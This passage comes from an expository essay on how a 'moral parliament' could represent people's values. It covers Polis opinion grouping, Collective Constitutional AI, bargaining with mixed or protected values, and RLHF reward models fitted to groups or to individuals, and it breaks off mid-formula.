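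In practice, participants only partly define the dimensions of a Polis conversation, although Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write in *Polis*, the platform's founding paper, that "participants themselves define" them. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. Across 112 of the conversations, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although the share was lower in a typical conversation than in the largest ones. Polis sets the votes on rejected statements to zero before it forms groups. A convener can therefore add or remove a question like the one that moved C's supporters.

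The software also affects which statements people see. Since 2018, Polis has given priority to statements that separate people on the map, except during a bug that lasted from March 2025 to July 2026. It also favours statements that attract agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if the two are equally far from the centre of the map. People who cast fewer than seven votes usually don't count towards the groups, unless they voted on every available statement.

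Polis sorts participants into two to five groups. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a number, and five in only three. The numbers are low partly because Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated them from scratch using the final votes and kept the other settings, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. Twelve conversations now had five groups.

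The order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived could change the result. Chance was not the main reason for such changes. In a separate check with six random starting points for 180 conversations, the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases. Because order can matter, two populations with the same final opinions might have different numbers of delegates if an organiser seated one for each Polis group. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, and recommends that conveners run their own analysis after voting ends.

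A more basic problem, according to Grossi (2026) in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, is that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no answers. Some participants also end up far from the centre of their group, so a delegate at the centre would represent them badly. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops the platform, states in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that a convener could define them by responses to a few hand-picked statements.

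### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis uses its groups to find statements with broad support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores each statement. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement. The estimate is the number who agreed plus 1, divided by the number who voted plus 2, so a statement without votes starts at a half. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the score. This is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority, because even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members all oppose it.

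The score has the same form as the Nash product when delegates average their members' utilities and every group has equal weight, so it depends heavily on who shares a group. Suppose the hundred people in the budget example vote on the statement "C should receive no money", and all of A's and B's supporters agree while all of C's disagree.

| Groups | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | 0.08 |
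| A, and B with C | 0.73 |
| A with C, and B | 0.82 |

C's ten supporters can block the statement if they have a group of their own, but not if they share one with either of the other camps.

Because Polis weights groups equally, it can also rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't approve above one that most of each group approves, even when both have the same total approval. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements, each with 60 approvals. If 60% of each group approves the first statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the small adjustment for missing votes. If all 30 members of the small group but only 30 of the 70 approve the second, it scores 1 × 3/7, or about 0.43, and ranks higher. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, which correspond to headcount weighting, the first would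 win by 0.60 to 0.55. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the first would also win there, by 0.60 to 0.43.

Blair and colleagues object mainly to relying on a single way of dividing people. To score a statement, their alternative divides participants by whether they approve each of the other statements, measures how well the statement bridges each division, and averages the results. One version, which they call pairwise disagreement, compares every pair of people who approve a statement and scores it higher the more they disagree about the other statements. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those from the Polis method.

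This removes the need to choose a number of groups, but the result still depends on which questions are selected. Because the score is an average over statements, a division that appears in ten near-identical statements counts ten times. The method ranks statements rather than seating delegates, so an organiser who wants negotiators would still have to decide whom each one represents.

### Collective Constitutional AI

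In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a language model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and were representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

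Polis found two groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' agreement rates and took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the principles Anthropic already used. The last statement to qualify had a score of 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in each group, or with unanimous agreement in one and about 72% in the other.

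The two groups' disagreement kept some popular positions off the final list. One was that the AI should put the collective good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across both groups, so the list takes no side between them. Bargaining delegates might have looked for a compromise, but a filter can only accept or reject statements that people have written.

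Grouping probably made little difference to most of the list. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, when all votes go one way, to 1, when they split evenly. The median was only 0.25, so a simple vote count would have favoured many of the same statements. Grouping matters most for contested statements, few of which scored high enough to come near the cut-off.

Merging duplicates may have mattered more. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles, and three about accessibility for disabled people became one. The team wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its account of the project, Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and was unsure whether it had made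 the right choice. The repeated statements could have been evidence of how many people cared about an idea, or an accident of which statements Polis showed them.

The team trained one model on the resulting 75 principles and another on Anthropic's own. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The team trained no model on principles chosen with a different grouping, so these results don't show whether two groups were the right number.

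Polis may not produce the best summary of what people want. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries produced by Polis and two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a method based on voting theory than by the one from Polis. By August 2026, Agora and Voxit, two platforms in the Polis family, had stopped using Polis's original software to compute groups.

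### Values cards and ready-made worldviews

Another response to the experiment was to collect more specific values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that many of the statements people endorsed on Polis were too vague to guide a model. Two people who both endorse honesty may mean different things by it. In their scheme, a chatbot interviews each participant about what she pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and writes the answer on a "values card". Honesty is then separated into several values, such as qualifying one's claims to match the evidence, speaking so that others won't misunderstand, and saying what feels authentic even when it is hard.

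With such detail, almost every participant could end up with her own value, so Klingefjord and colleagues merge cards that express the same value. They tried the method with 500 Americans, asking about abortion, parenting and the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021. Merging left 85 values, about one for every six participants. If each value had a delegate, the size of the parliament would depend on how aggressively the researchers merged the cards. If the delegates also had equal weight, the influence of each family of similar values would depend on it too.

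They don't seat delegates, however. Participants read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judge whether the person has become wiser. If a majority thinks so, the researchers draw an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows. They rank the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, so its position doesn't simply reflect how many people submitted it. In the abortion case, a value that came from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part, while its position by direct votes fell slightly.

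Klingefjord and colleagues considered averaging and clustering values but rejected both. They argue that people in different situations need different values, and that an average loses the information about which value suits which situation. They also argue that people learn, and that averages or widely shared values would represent "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". After the exercise, 89% of participants thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. But participants judged stories that a language model had written to make each change in values look like progress, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the answers. Majority agreement about wisdom also guarantees nothing to people whose values the majority considers unwise.

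The research organisation Rethink Priorities does not sort people in its Moral Parliament Tool, a web application for exploring how to spend charitable money. Its designers describe a number of worldviews in advance, and a user divides the seats among them and chooses a rule for combining their views. The list of worldviews therefore sets the granularity, or how finely values are divided into types. If a list contained three varieties of utilitarianism and one of Kantianism, a user who gave each entry the same number of seats would give utilitarians 75% of the parliament. The same user might not have done so if the list had one entry for utilitarianism and one for Kantianism. Users can correct for this if they think about it, but a designer who automatically gave each worldview equal weight would build the effect into every result.

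### Letting disagreement set the number of delegates

Economists have also proposed rules under which the number of delegates depends on how much people disagree. In *How to choose a non-manipulable delegation?*, Can, Csóka and Ergin (2017) consider whom to invite to a peace conference. Each person ranks the issues by priority, and each delegate represents one ranking. The organiser sets a threshold for each possible number of delegates. She starts with the most common ranking. If its share of the population reaches the threshold for one delegate, it gets the only seat. Otherwise she adds the second most common ranking and checks whether the two together reach the threshold for two, and so on.

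The first threshold must be above 50%, and each later one must be at least halfway between the previous threshold and 100%. With t delegates, the share of people whose exact ranking has no delegate is therefore below 1/2^t, which is less than half for one delegate and less than a quarter for two. In one of the paper's examples, the thresholds for the first three delegates are 51%, 76% and 89%. A population that divides 31/29/29/11 gets three delegates. Populations that divide 78/12/10 and 55/12/11/11/11 each get only one, although in the second, 45% of people have no delegate who shares their ranking.

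Can and colleagues prove that these are the only rules with all four of the following properties. If everyone ranks one issue above another, so does every delegate. If two populations would each choose the same delegation, the merged population chooses it too. The rule depends only on how many people hold each ranking, not on the content of the ranking. And nobody can bring in a delegate closer to her own views by misreporting them. This last property explains why the thresholds rise so steeply. If the people without a delegate outnumbered the supporters of the least popular delegate, they could all report the same ranking and win a seat for it. The rules prevent this by requiring each delegate to have more supporters than all the excluded rankings combined.

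Suppose that in the budget example each cause's supporters share one ranking. If the thresholds are 51% for one delegate and 76% for two, A's sixty supporters are enough for a single delegate, who would give A the whole budget. If the thresholds are two thirds and five sixths, A and B each get a delegate but C doesn't. C gets a seat only if the threshold for two delegates is above 90%, because A and B together have 90% support. Can and colleagues address who gets a seat, but not how much weight each delegate should have.

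Since the rule ignores the content of the rankings, it treats rankings with one minor difference as completely different. Three issues allow six rankings, and four allow 24. Suppose the organiser adds an issue that splits A's sixty supporters into two camps of thirty, while everyone else still agrees with their own group. The population now divides 30/30/30/10 and, with thresholds of 51%, 76% and 89%, needs three delegates instead of one. B's supporters gain a seat because A's supporters disagree about an issue that may have nothing to do with the budget.

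## People who hold several values at once

Few people care about only one thing. Someone who scores high on benevolence in Schwartz's list of values also has a score for security, tradition and the rest. An organiser could represent such a person in four ways. She could assign him to the nearest value group, divide his weight among several groups, create a group for his mixture of values, or give him a personal delegate whose utility function includes all his values.

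### Four treatments of the same person

Suppose Alice cares only about cause A, while Bob cares half about A and half about B. They have equal weight, and nobody spends anything if they don't agree.

If Bob has his own delegate who adds up his two values, the delegate's utility is 0.5a + 0.5b. Because a and b add up to 1, this is 0.5 however the delegates divide the budget. The Nash product is a × 0.5, which is highest when A gets the whole budget.

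If the organiser instead divides Bob's weight equally between a delegate for A and a delegate for B, A has a total weight of 1.5 and B has 0.5. A gets 75% of the budget and B gets 25%.

Bob is equally close to both groups, so assigning him to the nearest one doesn't give a clear answer. A gets the whole budget if he joins A's group and half if he joins B's, so a slight change in one of his survey answers could move half the budget.

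If Bob's mixture had its own group, he would be the only member here, and the group's delegate would be his personal delegate. In a larger population, weighting groups by headcount would also make group delegates equivalent to personal delegates, provided that everyone in the group had exactly the same mixture. If all groups had equal weight, the result would depend on how many mixtures the organiser recognised. Ten values can form 1,023 combinations, even if she ignores how much weight each value has.

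The table compares Alice and Bob with two larger populations, in which the mixed people put 60% of their weight on A and 40% on B.

| Treatment of mixed people | Alice and Bob | 60 for A, 30 for B, 10 mixed | 100 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest group | 100/0 or 50/50 | 70/30 | 100/0 |
| Divided weight | 75/25 | 66/34 | 60/40 |
| Personal delegates who add | 100/0 | 67.6/32.4 | 100/0 |
| Own group, equal group weights, adding | 100/0 | 54.9/45.1 | 100/0 |

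The first three treatments give nearly the same result when only a tenth of the population is mixed, but when everyone is mixed, B gets either 40% or nothing, depending on the treatment.

If Bob would happily swap any amount of B for the same amount of A, he loses nothing when the whole budget goes to A. If his weight were divided, Alice would lose a quarter of the budget and he would gain nothing. But if he would be dismayed to see B abandoned, a delegate who adds up his values misrepresents him.

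Bob doesn't have to be evenly divided for this to happen. With a delegate who adds, B gets nothing unless he cares more than twice as much about B as about A. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which the second of two donors cares three times as much about B as about A, and the Nash formula splits the money 75/25 in favour of A. They show that under this formula, each donor can be thought of as spending her contribution in proportion to the utility she gets from each cause. Because A receives three times as much money as B, the second donor gets equal utility from both and spends half her contribution on A. Her support for A therefore depends on what the other donor wants. If the organiser had divided her weight in advance, a quarter of it would have gone to A whatever the other donor wanted.

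### Why dividing weight multiplies the values

Suppose Bob puts a fraction m of his weight on A and the rest, 1 − m, on B. With Alice's delegate, the Nash product is

a × a^m × b^(1−m).

The last two factors belong to Bob. A single delegate with weight 1 and utility a^m × b^(1−m) would contribute the same to the product, so dividing Bob's weight is equivalent to giving him a utility function that multiplies his values. The whole product is a^(1+m) × b^(1−m), so A gets (1 + m)/2 of the budget, which is 75% when m is a half.

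Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas utility function. It falls to zero if either cause gets nothing, however much the other gets, so no amount of one value can fully replace the other. An organiser who divides people's weight assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they all have this kind of utility function.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, describe the same equivalence in a market for private goods. If each consumer buys only one good, their total purchases are those of a single Cobb–Douglas consumer whose exponent for each good is the share of total income held by the consumers who buy it. But no mixture of other consumers behaves like one who adds up the value of different goods. Likewise, single-cause delegates in a parliament can't reproduce a Bob who is content for B to get nothing, because any delegate for B with positive weight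 would then make the Nash product zero.

Totals therefore can't show whether individuals have mixed preferences. In another of Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's examples, a population spends 1 unit on one good and 2 on another. The first good's price rises from 1 to 32, while the second's falls from 64 to 32. If everyone has the same mixed tastes, the change hurts them as much as losing half their income at the old prices. If one person buys only the first good and another buys only the second, the second person gains the equivalent of 2 units and the first loses just under 1, so the total effect is positive. An organiser who knew only how much support each cause had could likewise misjudge who would benefit from a decision.

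The equivalence with a multiplying utility function is exact only if the disagreement point is worth zero to every delegate. If A were guaranteed 20% of the budget even without a deal, delegates with divided weights would split the other 80% three to one, giving A 80% in total. If Bob instead had a single delegate who multiplied the full shares, A would get slightly less, 78.6%, because that delegate counts everything A receives, whereas a separate A delegate counts only gains above the guarantee.

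### How easily one value replaces another

Adding and multiplying are two points on a scale that economists call the elasticity of substitution. If B becomes 1% more expensive relative to A, a person with elasticity σ chooses about σ per cent less B relative to A. Someone who wants fixed proportions has an elasticity of zero, and someone who adds has an infinite elasticity. If Bob cares equally about both causes, his elasticity determines how much B gets.

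| Bob's elasticity | His utility | Division (A/B, in %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the smaller of a and b | 50/50 |
| 1 | √a × √b | 75/25 |
| 2 | (√a + √b)² | 85/15 |
| Infinite | 0.5a + 0.5b | 100/0 |

*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors of the first kind, who want to fund several charities in fixed proportions. These donors have no reason to exaggerate under the Nash formula. Suppose Bob puts 40% of his weight on A and 60% on B. If he wants those proportions, the budget splits equally whether he tells the truth or pretends to care only about B. If he instead adds up the value of what A and B each receive, B gets nothing when he is honest and half when he pretends. If the organiser divides his weight between them, B gets 30% when he is honest and half when he pretends. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024)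 proves that, for people who want fixed proportions, the Nash formula is the only continuous rule that guarantees groups a certain fair share and prevents any group from gaining by lying.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) estimated the elasticity for moral judgements in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Participants saw 21 versions, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for each civilian killed, and most versions allowed intermediate choices. They answered all 21 twice, with different information each time about whether the soldiers or civilians had supported the war.

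In at least one of the two rounds, 71% of participants chose a compromise that spared some civilians and saved some soldiers. Another 21% (367 people) gave the same extreme answer every time. The remaining 8% switched between extremes without compromising, as someone who adds their values together might do when the numbers change. The average answers fitted an elasticity of about 2.

An average across people can hide the same mixture of types that market totals can. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that when there are two goods, people who each add up their values, but at rates of exchange that differ from person to person, can together look like a single person with an elasticity of 2. The individual compromises are better evidence than the average that many people don't add. They were also fairly consistent. In the baseline round, 59% of the people who compromised never contradicted their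 other choices, whereas simulated participants who answered at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times.

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that a prohibition on harming bystanders can't be weighed against other values. He replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises, and *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answered that the theory can't explain compromises that are consistent with one another. That consistency supports giving a person one delegate with a mixed utility function. But the mixture depended on the circumstances. Civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 when neither side's victims had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported it. A delegate may therefore have the wrong instructions if they are based on a value profile measured in a different setting.

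Charitable donations might seem a closer match for the budget example. In *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving* (Null 2011), more than 200 donors divided gifts among similar charities. According to an earlier version of the paper, 70% gave to more than one of three development charities. When gifts to one charity attracted more matching money, few donors moved everything to it. Donors forfeited matching funds worth 25% of their gifts.

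But people can split donations for reasons that have little to do with how they value the results. Null attributes about two thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving to a particular charity, and the rest to caution about how much good each gift would do. A delegate directing a collective budget has no obvious reason to preserve a donor's warm glow.

Some splitting may also come from habit or confusion. In three scenarios in *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025), people gave an average of 13% to 19% of the money to a clearly less efficient charity, although both charities helped the same kind of people. When another group had to say which allocation would do the most good, 28% of their answers still included something for the less efficient charity. An organiser who inferred Bob's elasticity from how he splits donations would therefore probably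 set it too low.

The elasticity also depends on which causes she compares. Filiz-Ozbay and Uler (2018), in *Demand for Giving to Multiple Charities*, offered donors a rebate on gifts to one charity. This drew donations away from a charity with a similar cause, but not from one with a complementary cause. Malaria nets and vaccines might be close substitutes for someone who would never accept either as a replacement for freedom of speech, so a single number can't describe how willing a person is to trade one cause for another.

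### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call values "protected" or "sacred" when people treat them as not open to trade-offs. *Do I care for you or for me?* defines protected values as those that override cost-benefit calculations. *Big Data in Insurance*, which reviews research on them, reports that people either set an extremely high price for giving them up or refuse any compromise, often getting angry at the suggestion.

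If Bob refuses any outcome that gives B less than 40%, his delegate needs a utility function that falls to zero below that level. Multiplying his values isn't enough, because it stops B from getting nothing but still lets enough money for A compensate for reducing B to almost nothing. With the limit in place, the Nash solution is 60% for A and 40% for B, whether Bob adds or multiplies his values above the limit. If Alice also refuses anything below 70% for A, no division satisfies them both and they spend nothing.

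Protected values could therefore make a delegate very powerful, which would give people a reason to claim their ordinary preferences were sacred. The organiser might require evidence, such as past sacrifices, or limit how many refusals each person can make. Both remedies would disadvantage people who refuse sincerely but can't prove it.

### A parliament inside each person

A moral parliament could also have two levels. Delegates for each person's values would first bargain in an inner parliament, and then that person's delegate would meet everyone else's in an outer one. The inner delegates might represent single values, moral theories or possible versions of the person.

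*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes the last of these. It applies Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition to one person and tries to answer the philosopher David Sobel's objection to theories that define what is good for you as what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise. Sobel pointed out that your views change over time, so there would be many such advisers, and they could disagree. In the proposal, an AI simulates versions of the person that start from different times and develop in different ways. Some of them form a parliament, where they trade and vote.

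This gives a way to combine the advisers but leaves open how to choose them. If most of the person's possible lives would drive him insane, randomly selected members might produce "a vote by the mad". Also, no member will have lived all the lives they have to compare. One reader of the original post asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person if people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. Another worried that the simulated selves might serve their own interests, for instance by advising the person to become more like them.

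With the Nash formula, an inner parliament's result can pass to the outer one without loss, as it could from groups whose delegates multiplied their members' gains. If one of Bob's selves has weight m in his inner parliament and Bob has weight w in the outer one, that self's gain has the exponent w × m, as it would if everybody's selves met in one assembly. The conditions on disagreement points and lotteries are the same as for groups.

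The inner parliament also has to give the outer one a score for every outcome, not just its decision. On their own, Bob's two halves would split the budget 50/50. If his delegate treats that split as a demand for fixed proportions, the outer parliament also chooses 50/50. In one large assembly, the half of Bob that cares about A would side with Alice, and A would get 75%. If the inner parliament reports only a single favourite, even more information is lost, including any second choice that Alice might have shared.

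The result can also change if the two levels use different rules. If Bob's inner parliament adds up utilities and the outer one multiplies them, A gets everything. If the inner parliament decides by majority, a value with 51% of Bob's weight controls his delegate. Majority rule may be reasonable if Bob makes his own decisions that way, but an organiser who imposed it would in effect be assigning him to the nearest group.

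### Degrees of membership

Soft clustering methods group people by giving each person a degree or probability of membership in every group. These numbers depend heavily on the method used, so they don't simply measure how a person's weight should be divided.

Suppose a survey has a scale on which A's supporters average 0 and B's average 10, and Carol scores 4. If the scale measures how much people care about each cause, she is 60% for A and 40% for B. Fuzzy c-means, a common method based on distance, usually makes membership inversely proportional to the squared distance from each group's centre. Carol's distances are 4 and 6, so her membership in A is 69%. A statistical model instead compares how likely each group is to produce her score. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, she has a 92% chance of belonging to A.

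This probability also depends on group size. If A's group is twice as large as B's, the probability rises to 96%. Someone who scores 5, halfway between the two, would have a 67% chance of belonging to A's group just because it is larger. Splitting each person's weight in proportion to these probabilities would therefore shift the weight of people in the middle towards the larger group.

The figures also respond differently to more data. If Carol scores 4 on a second, independent question of the same kind, the model's probability that she belongs to A rises to 99%, but her values are still split 60/40. The model assumes that everyone is really one type or the other, so her second middling answer counts as further evidence about which type she is.

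### Three meanings of a mixed profile

A profile that reads "70% A, 30% B" can mean that a person is unsure which cause matters, that they care about both, or that the organiser doesn't know which one they care about.

If they are unsure themselves, each thinks that A is probably what matters but that B might be. Each could have an inner parliament with credences as weights, as in Bostrom's original proposal, or maximise expected value. These methods can divide money very differently, as an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows. Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as good a use of money as soup kitchens, and 40% in one on which it is five times worse. If the theories' values are comparable, maximising expected value gives everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues' bargaining method splits her money 60/40.

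Either answer should be provisional, because an uncertain person wants to act on whatever she learns. If strong evidence appeared that B is what matters, all hundred people might change their minds at once. So, unlike a delegate with a fixed mixture of values, they have reason to spend some of the budget on finding out what matters, or to save some of it until they know more.

People who really care about both causes would still want to fund both if they had no doubts left. Each needs a delegate with a mixed utility function, and the organiser has to find out how readily they would give up one cause for the other. If all their utility functions add the values of the two causes, A gets the whole budget, but if they all multiply them, the budget splits 70/30. Asking people how much they care about each cause isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The organiser could also ask what they would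 choose if one cause became more expensive, or whether they would accept nothing for B in return for a larger budget for A.

If only the organiser is uncertain, each person cares about a single cause and knows which one. About seventy people support A and thirty support B. Assigning everyone to the nearest group would give A the whole budget, while splitting each person's weight 70/30 between the two would come close to the right answer.

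Here dividing weight can be justified without assuming that anyone multiplies values. In the logarithm of the Nash product, a person who supports A contributes log a, and one who supports B contributes log b. If the organiser thinks Bob supports A with probability 0.7, his expected contribution is 0.7 log a + 0.3 log b, the same as if she divides his weight. Her errors about individuals will mostly cancel in a large population if they are independent, but not if a badly worded question misleads her about everyone in the same way. If she can ask Bob which cause he supports, she has no reason to give any of his weight to the other one.

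## What AI training experiments show about individual and group models

An organiser who can't ask everybody about every decision has to predict what people want from a limited number of answers. Developers of language models have the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They can fit one reward model for everyone, one for each group, or one for each person. A personal model is fitted to little data, so chance can distort it, while a group model uses more data but treats the group's members as alike.

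The experiments on individual and group models measure how accurately a reward model predicts people's choices, or how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers. None of them involves bargaining, so they can show how well a delegate might represent someone, but not what a parliament of such delegates would agree on.

### One reward model for two groups

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r_1 and r_2, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r_1 − r_2)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

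When people disagree, a single model fits the average of their choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit on the resulting error for each group in *MaxMin-RLHF*. This limit is higher for groups that have unusual preferences and for groups that supply little of the data. To test this, they had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with conflicting instructions and varied the groups' relative size. The first two columns of results show how often one shared reward model predicted each group's choices.

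| Ratio of group sizes | Larger group | Smaller group | Average, groups equal | Average by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Chakraborty and colleagues report total accuracy as the simple average of the two groups, and it falls steadily as the ratio rises. If accuracy is weighted by headcount instead, it is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. Whether the single model failed therefore depends on whether one gives equal weight to each group or to each person.

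Their remedy has two stages, the first of which sorts the raters into groups. It starts with two reward models, assigns each person to the model that makes her recorded choices more probable, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. This resembles k-means, but uses the probability of each person's choices instead of distances. After four rounds it had sorted all 60 raters correctly. But the experimenters had created two groups and set the algorithm to look for two.

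The second stage trains the language model. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. For one pair of groups, the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 60% by the smaller group's. A model trained on a single reward, with the larger group in a 10:1 majority, won 55.1% and 45.1%, so raising the lowest reward helped the smaller group a lot without hurting the larger one.

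Raising the lowest reward ignores group size. In the budget example, it would give each cause a third, whether the organiser applied it to three groups or a hundred people. The rule also needs the groups' rewards to be on a common scale. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change any predicted choice, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, but it could change which group counts as worst off. The Nash formula avoids this problem by counting only gains over the disagreement point.

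### People between prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) allows people to fall between groups. The method places answers in a space where each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of several shared prototypes. Training finds the prototypes and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the prototypes stay fixed and a few comparisons are enough to estimate their weights.

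The method did very well when the experimenters built groups into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to images to create two groups with different tastes. The method predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences. In another, they simulated populations with two to six personas and tried one to eight prototypes. Given enough data, accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the number of personas. In a separate simulation with too few comparisons per person, extra prototypes made predictions worse.

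The result was different with real raters, who chose between summaries of Reddit posts in the TL;DR dataset. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. An earlier method with a separate component for each user reached 61.7%, though it used a much larger model.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how researchers collect such data. TL;DR's creators gave raters strict instructions and kept only those who agreed with them often enough. In a popular dataset of image comparisons, users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged. Data like this can't settle whether groups matter, because the collectors discouraged or removed most of the disagreement beforehand.

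### Groups found in real ratings

A better test uses questions on which people are free to disagree. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used ratings of political opinions, toxic chatbot conversations and hate speech, among other things. Each value profile is a short text rather than a list of scores. A language model writes it from some of a person's ratings, describing the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model learns to predict the person's other ratings from the profile.

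To form groups from the data, the researchers randomly selected 100 of these descriptions and calculated how well each one predicted each person's ratings. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight descriptions that predicted ratings best overall when each person was matched with the description that fit them best. They assigned new raters to groups in the same way.

Sorensen and colleagues measured the usable information about a person by how much it reduced the error in predicting her ratings, compared with knowing nothing about her. Sorting people into two groups kept 60% of this information for 160 raters of toxic conversations and 51% for about 10,000 Americans answering opinion questions. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each person. For hate speech ratings from 864 people, eight groups also helped but did not come close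 to personal descriptions.

This is the strongest evidence here that a few delegates can represent many people. But it compares group descriptions with personal descriptions, and even the personal ones lost up to 30% of the information in people's own ratings. A model given a person's actual ratings predicted best. Members of the eight groups may therefore have differed in ways that no short description captured.

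The groups also predicted better than familiar demographic categories. Dividing the toxicity raters into two groups worked better than dividing them by country, and four groups worked better than religiosity for the hate speech raters or ideology for the Americans. The method was not given data on the Americans' politics, yet one of its groups was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. However, all the demographic information together predicted the Americans' opinions better than personal descriptions did, and political affiliation accounted for much of the difference.

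Outside politics, demographics seem to matter less. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict ratings in five tasks from raters' demographic attributes. The predictions improved, but mainly because the models learned the habits of individual raters. If each demographic group had one delegate, people who disagree would often share a delegate.

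### Matching proportions without names

Because many datasets don't record who made which comparison, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) look for a small set of reward models whose disagreements match the population's. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, models with 60% of the total weight should rank it higher. The method fits the first model to these percentages. It fits each later model to the remaining error, then readjusts all the weights.

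They proved that the number of models needed depends on how much error one accepts, not on how many people there are. They then trained up to eight models on each of four datasets. Three contained human judgements, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 people per comparison, and the fourth used scores from ten existing reward models instead. On all four, two to four models matched the percentages better than any single ranking of the answers could. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

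The standard of comparison is strict because a single ranking has to put one answer first, which amounts to predicting that 100% of people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer that answer, a single Bradley–Terry model could instead give it a probability of 60% and match the split exactly.

The reward models also may not correspond to groups of people. Suppose half the population prefers short answers over long ones, and half prefers formal answers over casual ones. One model might like short, formal answers and another long, casual ones. A second pair, one for short, casual answers and one for long, formal ones, would match the percentages equally well. If everyone who likes short answers also likes formal ones, the second pair represents nobody. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mixture of preferences can't be determined from percentages, and they don't try to recover it. Their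 approach may be enough to produce a variety of answers, but an organiser who wanted delegates with real constituents would have to know which preferences each person expressed.

### Shared scores and personal weights

Between group models and fully separate personal ones there is a compromise. Everybody shares a small number of scoring functions, and each person has her own weights on them. With K functions, person i's score for an answer is

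r_i = w_i1 × φ_1 + w_i2 × φ_2 + … + w_iK × φ_K,

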